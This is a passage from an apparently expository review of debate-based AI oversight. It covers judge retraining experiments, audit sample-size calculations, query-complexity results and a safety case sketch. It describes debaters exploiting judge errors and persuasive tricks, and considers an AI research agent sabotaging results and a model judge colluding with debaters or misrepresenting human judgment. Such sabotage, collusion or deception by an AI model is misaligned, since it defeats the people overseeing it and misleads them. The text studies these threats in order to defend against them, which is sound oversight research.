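| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

As the lone proposer searched harder, its accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, because it found unusual sets of cells that made the judge confident in a wrong class. With a critic, accuracy stayed within about 4 points of its level at the weakest setting.

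The critic prevented most of the damage but added little beyond that. Even at the best setting for each collection, debate between equally strong players beat the average over random cells by less than 3 points. Debate seems to have worked mainly by keeping the proposer away from the judge's rare errors. On these images, averaging the judge's scores over random evidence could have achieved much the same result. That would rarely work for text, since a few random lines from a book seldom answer a question about it.

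*My personal research agenda version 1* reports about 95 per cent for debate and 90 per cent for consultancy on digits. These figures are close enough to the first row of the table that they may come from an earlier run of the same experiment, so they add little independent support.

### What changed when the judge was retrained

The researchers then trained new judges on-policy, with the true classes as labels. For each image, the two sides searched for good moves against the current judge, considering 1,296 possible plays. The judge received the resulting cells and the proposer's class, and assigned a probability to each of the ten classes. One small training step then raised its probability for the true class, and the two sides searched again against the updated judge.

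Let θ stand for the judge's parameters, and let s_θ(x) be the play that the two sides choose on image x against that judge. The training loss is

L(θ) = average over images of −log J_θ(true class, given s_θ(x))

Changing θ affects the loss by changing the judge's reading of a given play, and it can also change which play the sides choose. Each training step accounts only for the first effect and treats the play as fixed. This is a reasonable approximation because a tiny change to the judge usually leaves the best play on an image unchanged. When the best play does change, the loss can jump, but the researchers had no trouble with instability. The debaters had no parameters of their own and always responded to the newest judge, so they could not fall behind it as trained language models might.

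The next table compares the proposer's accuracy with frozen and retrained judges. The ranges cover three different rules for scoring the critic.

| Set-up | Digits, frozen | Digits, retrained | Altered clothing, frozen | Altered clothing, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 90.4% | 94.4% | 50.6% | 75.5% |
| Debate, two cells per turn | 95.3% | 93.4–94.1% | 73.3% | 75.4–76.2% |
| Debate, one cell per turn | 95.3% | 88.3–88.9% | 73.6% | 65.5–67.5% |

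Retraining removed debate's advantage, mostly by making consultancy better. The researchers found no clear explanation for the poor results with one cell per turn.

This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of retraining. The lone proposer searched every set of cells against the frozen judge but only about 2 per cent of them against the retrained one, so it had less chance of finding the retrained judge's errors. The retrained judge also saw which class the proposer had named, while the frozen judge saw only cells. Still, the result suggests that if debate beats consultancy in language-model experiments only when the judge is frozen, the opponent may be compensating for the judge's lack of training and not improving the decisions of a good judge.

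### Why the judge believed the proposer

The retrained judge almost always chose the class that the proposer had named. Relying on the proposer was reasonable because it had seen the whole image, so this agreement is not necessarily a failure of oversight.

Suppose the judge accepted every claim, whatever the cells showed. The proposer could name any class and get the same high score, so its claims would carry no information about the true class, and the judge would make many mistakes. Training would then push the judge to lower its score when the cells contradicted the claim. After that, most false claims would score worse than true ones, and the proposer would usually name the true class. Accepting the proposer's claim is then the most accurate policy on the games that occur, as long as the judge would still reject the false claims it can detect.

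The remaining errors are lies that the judge cannot detect from four cells. For example, if the true class scores 0.8 and a false one scores 0.85 with carefully chosen cells, the proposer names the false class. More training cannot remove such an error if the judge's small network cannot tell the two cases apart.

A judge that agrees with nearly every claim may therefore be deterring lies or approving claims without checking them, and its ordinary verdicts look the same in both cases. A developer can tell which is happening by giving the judge debates with planted false claims. That test would also be useful for the Qwen judge that, according to Elasky and colleagues, mostly adopted its critic's view.

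What the judge was trained to predict mattered even when the labels were correct. In another version, the researchers trained the judge to predict whether the proposer's class was right, instead of the class itself. The judge's training loss fell steadily, but the proposer's accuracy collapsed. With ten of the 13 judges it ended at about 10 per cent, no better than guessing, and with the other three it reached at most 20.4 per cent.

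A likely reason is that the judge could predict failure accurately without preventing it. If the proposer names one of ten classes at random, a judge that calls every claim wrong is right 90 per cent of the time, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always gives the claim a 10 per cent chance. But it gives the proposer no incentive to name the true class. Language-model judges also often assess whether a solution is correct, so a developer who retrains one should track the proposer's accuracy as well as the judge's.

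The rules for the critic can fail too. Under one rule, both sides named a class before revealing any cells, and each side's goal was to make the judge score its own class higher. When both named the same class, neither could gain by choosing informative cells. On the digits, a judge that saw only the cells was then right 58 per cent of the time, about as often as with random cells. Letting the critic name its class after all the cells were visible raised this to 88 per cent.

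All these judges learned from correct answers, which the researchers had for every image. Debates over images from ten fixed classes also don't involve the verbal arguments that language models use. The experiments show that retraining can remove many of a judge's exploitable errors, but not how well it would work on open-ended debates.

### Auditing the judge with a few hundred verdicts

A few hundred human verdicts can show whether a model judge is coming to disagree with people more often. In an audit, the developer draws a random sample of current debates, asks people to judge them, and counts how often their verdicts differ from the model's.

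Suppose that people originally disagreed with the model on 10 per cent of debates, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 15 per cent. With p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.15, the number of verdicts needed is about

n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Setting z_α to 1.645 accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and setting z_β to 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. Then

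n = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05]² ≈ 252

These verdicts would cost about $1,130 and take 63 hours at Liu and colleagues' rates. The developer would expect about 25 disagreements at the old disagreement rate and 38 at the new one, and would treat 34 or more as a sign that the rate had risen. Smaller changes take many more verdicts to detect, with about 1,470 needed for a rise from 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 69 for a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

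The calculation assumes that the developer knows the original rate exactly. If the 10 per cent figure comes from an earlier audit of the same size, each audit needs about 540 verdicts. False alarms also become more likely with repeated audits. If nothing has changed and each audit has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a developer who runs 20 audits has a 64 per cent chance of at least one. Reducing that overall chance to about 5 per cent takes roughly 520 verdicts per audit when the original rate is known.

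The judge may disagree with people more often because the debates have become harder, even if it has not become worse. People would then also disagree more with one another, and a second human verdict on some of the debates would show whether they do. The audited debates must also stay out of the judge's training data until the audit is over, because agreement on debates it has already learned from would prove little.

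Random samples are a poor way to catch a trick while it is still rare. Even if the trick makes the model disagree with people every time, it has to appear in 5.6 per cent of debates before the overall disagreement rate rises from 10 to 15 per cent. A developer can look for new tricks sooner by adding debates with unusual wording or suddenly higher rewards to the audit. The developer needs to count these extra debates separately because they would distort the estimate for debates in general.

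### Errors that people share with the model

An audit that compares the judge with people misses the errors they share, and such errors may even make the judge appear to improve. Suppose the proposer discovers a rhetorical device that always persuades both people and the model, then uses it in half of its debates. People and the model agree on all of those debates, so if they still disagree on 10 per cent of the rest, the overall disagreement rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent. Measured agreement improves while the proposer wins more often with false answers. Devices like those that Liu and colleagues tested could have this effect.

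Adding debates on questions with known answers to the audit can expose some shared errors, but only if the debaters use the same tricks on those questions. For other questions, a developer could ask a few people to judge more carefully, with more time, access to the sources, and tools such as a calculator or a way to run disputed code. If these careful judges overturn many verdicts on which the model and ordinary judges agreed, the model and ordinary judges probably share a weakness. Careful verdicts cost more, so the developer could reserve them for a small random sample of the debates on which the model and ordinary judges agreed.

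### How little of a debate a judge may need to inspect

Audits would take less time if people did not have to read whole debates. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study what they call Debate Query Complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, whatever the dishonest debater does. The judge can inspect bits of the question or the transcript and decide where to look next based on what it has already seen.

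They obtain a small number through cross-examination. Suppose a computation with s steps gives the answer, and each step combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every step. If her final answer is wrong, at least one result does not follow from its two inputs, and Bob gives the number of that step. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then checks Alice's result and its two inputs. The total is

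log₂ s + 3

For a computation with a million steps, the judge inspects about 23 bits of a transcript that contains more than a million.

No method can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the question. Each inspected bit has two possible values, so a judge that inspects ℓ bits can follow at most 2^ℓ different paths. Together, those paths cover at most about 2^ℓ bits of the question, so a question with a million relevant bits requires about 20 inspections. Choosing at random which bits to inspect would save only a few inspections.

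Brown-Cohen and colleagues also apply cross-examination to the judge's own work. In an ordinary debate, the judge might have to read everything and make a long calculation. Here, Alice writes out that calculation too, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. They prove that if a polynomial-time judge can settle a problem by debate, the problem can also be settled with a number of inspections that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

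The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty step. It also assumes that everyone knows the judge's exact decision rule and that the judge makes the last check correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need so few inspections, and what happens when the judge is an opaque language model.

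In principle, debaters could also cross-examine a model judge's calculation. If the calculation took 10¹⁵ steps, a person would need to inspect only about 53 bits. This would show what verdict the model would give, but not whether people would agree with that verdict or whether it was true. Cross-examination can therefore replace running the judge, but an audit would still need human verdicts.

### When debaters have to search for the flaw

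*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) analyses debaters with limited computing power. One debater, Alice, divides her claim into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, picks one to dispute. They repeat this until a person can judge the claim that remains. Bob can also object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he proves it.

Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Alice lists two-thirds of the papers as meeting that standard. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of her list, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error by checking a paper from it at random. If she instead lists 50 papers out of 99, a single error could change the answer, and Bob might have to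 check all 50 to find it. He can object to that argument as too sensitive.

Let b be the sensitivity of Alice's argument, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. After d rounds of division, Bob has at least a 1/b^d chance of ending at a false claim. If each claim divides into 99 papers or smaller claims, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom after three rounds. If b is 4 throughout, Bob's chance is at least 1 in 64 per attempt, and about 190 attempts give him a 95 per cent chance of finding an error.

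This method makes honesty the best strategy on every question, not just on average, but it works only if Alice can divide a true claim in a way that tolerates small errors. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it relies only on people's answers and uses no information about how they reach them. In the worst case, finding the flaw takes a number of queries proportional to b^d. A model of human judgment could save people from answering most of these queries, but its errors would then affect which claims the debaters found and defended.

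Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater might define the same term differently in different parts of an argument. Each part could look sound on its own, so a person who saw only the last claim would miss the inconsistency. Auditors should therefore read some debates in full, even if a short check is enough for most.

### What a safety case requires of the judge

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by producing false results. They assume that a model simulates the human judge, and they require that people's systematic error about the truth and the model's systematic error about people each stay within some limit.

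These requirements correspond to the two parts of a stand-in judge's error, H(d) − T(d) and J(d) − H(d). Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they set limits only on systematic ones.

They suggest measuring people's errors with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare human verdicts with the truth. In other fields, researchers could at least check for known biases. They concede that results from mathematics may not carry over, that people may have biases nobody has noticed, and that nobody yet knows how much systematic error is acceptable.

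Among the model's errors, they worry most about a judge that deliberately misrepresents human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They propose testing whether the judge can deceive in this way, but are unsure whether the test would work for very capable judges. An audit gives more direct evidence if the developer samples the verdicts only after the judge has given them, because the verdicts then cannot depend on which ones people will check. The audit would still miss a judge that favoured false answers only where people would accept them too.

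Their plan continues training after the agent is in use, with a debate about every answer or action and an update to the agent at regular intervals. Let m be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates, T the total number of decisions, and ε the share of errors that remains even after successful debate training. Up to a constant factor, the total loss is then at most

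m × k × √T + m × ε × T

The first term is the loss incurred while learning from mistakes, and the second includes mistakes that the judge keeps rewarding. If the agent makes four times as many decisions, the first term doubles but the second quadruples. In a long deployment, the judge's systematic errors therefore matter more than the speed of retraining.

Buhl and colleagues add a stricter check for the agent's finished research papers. A specially trained version of the model debates each paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing each debate, it has a 0.03 per cent chance of passing five debates. A sound paper with a 95 per cent chance each time passes all five only 77 per cent of the time. But if a systematic error leads the judge to accept the false paper in every debate, the extra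 debates only cause more sound papers to be rejected.
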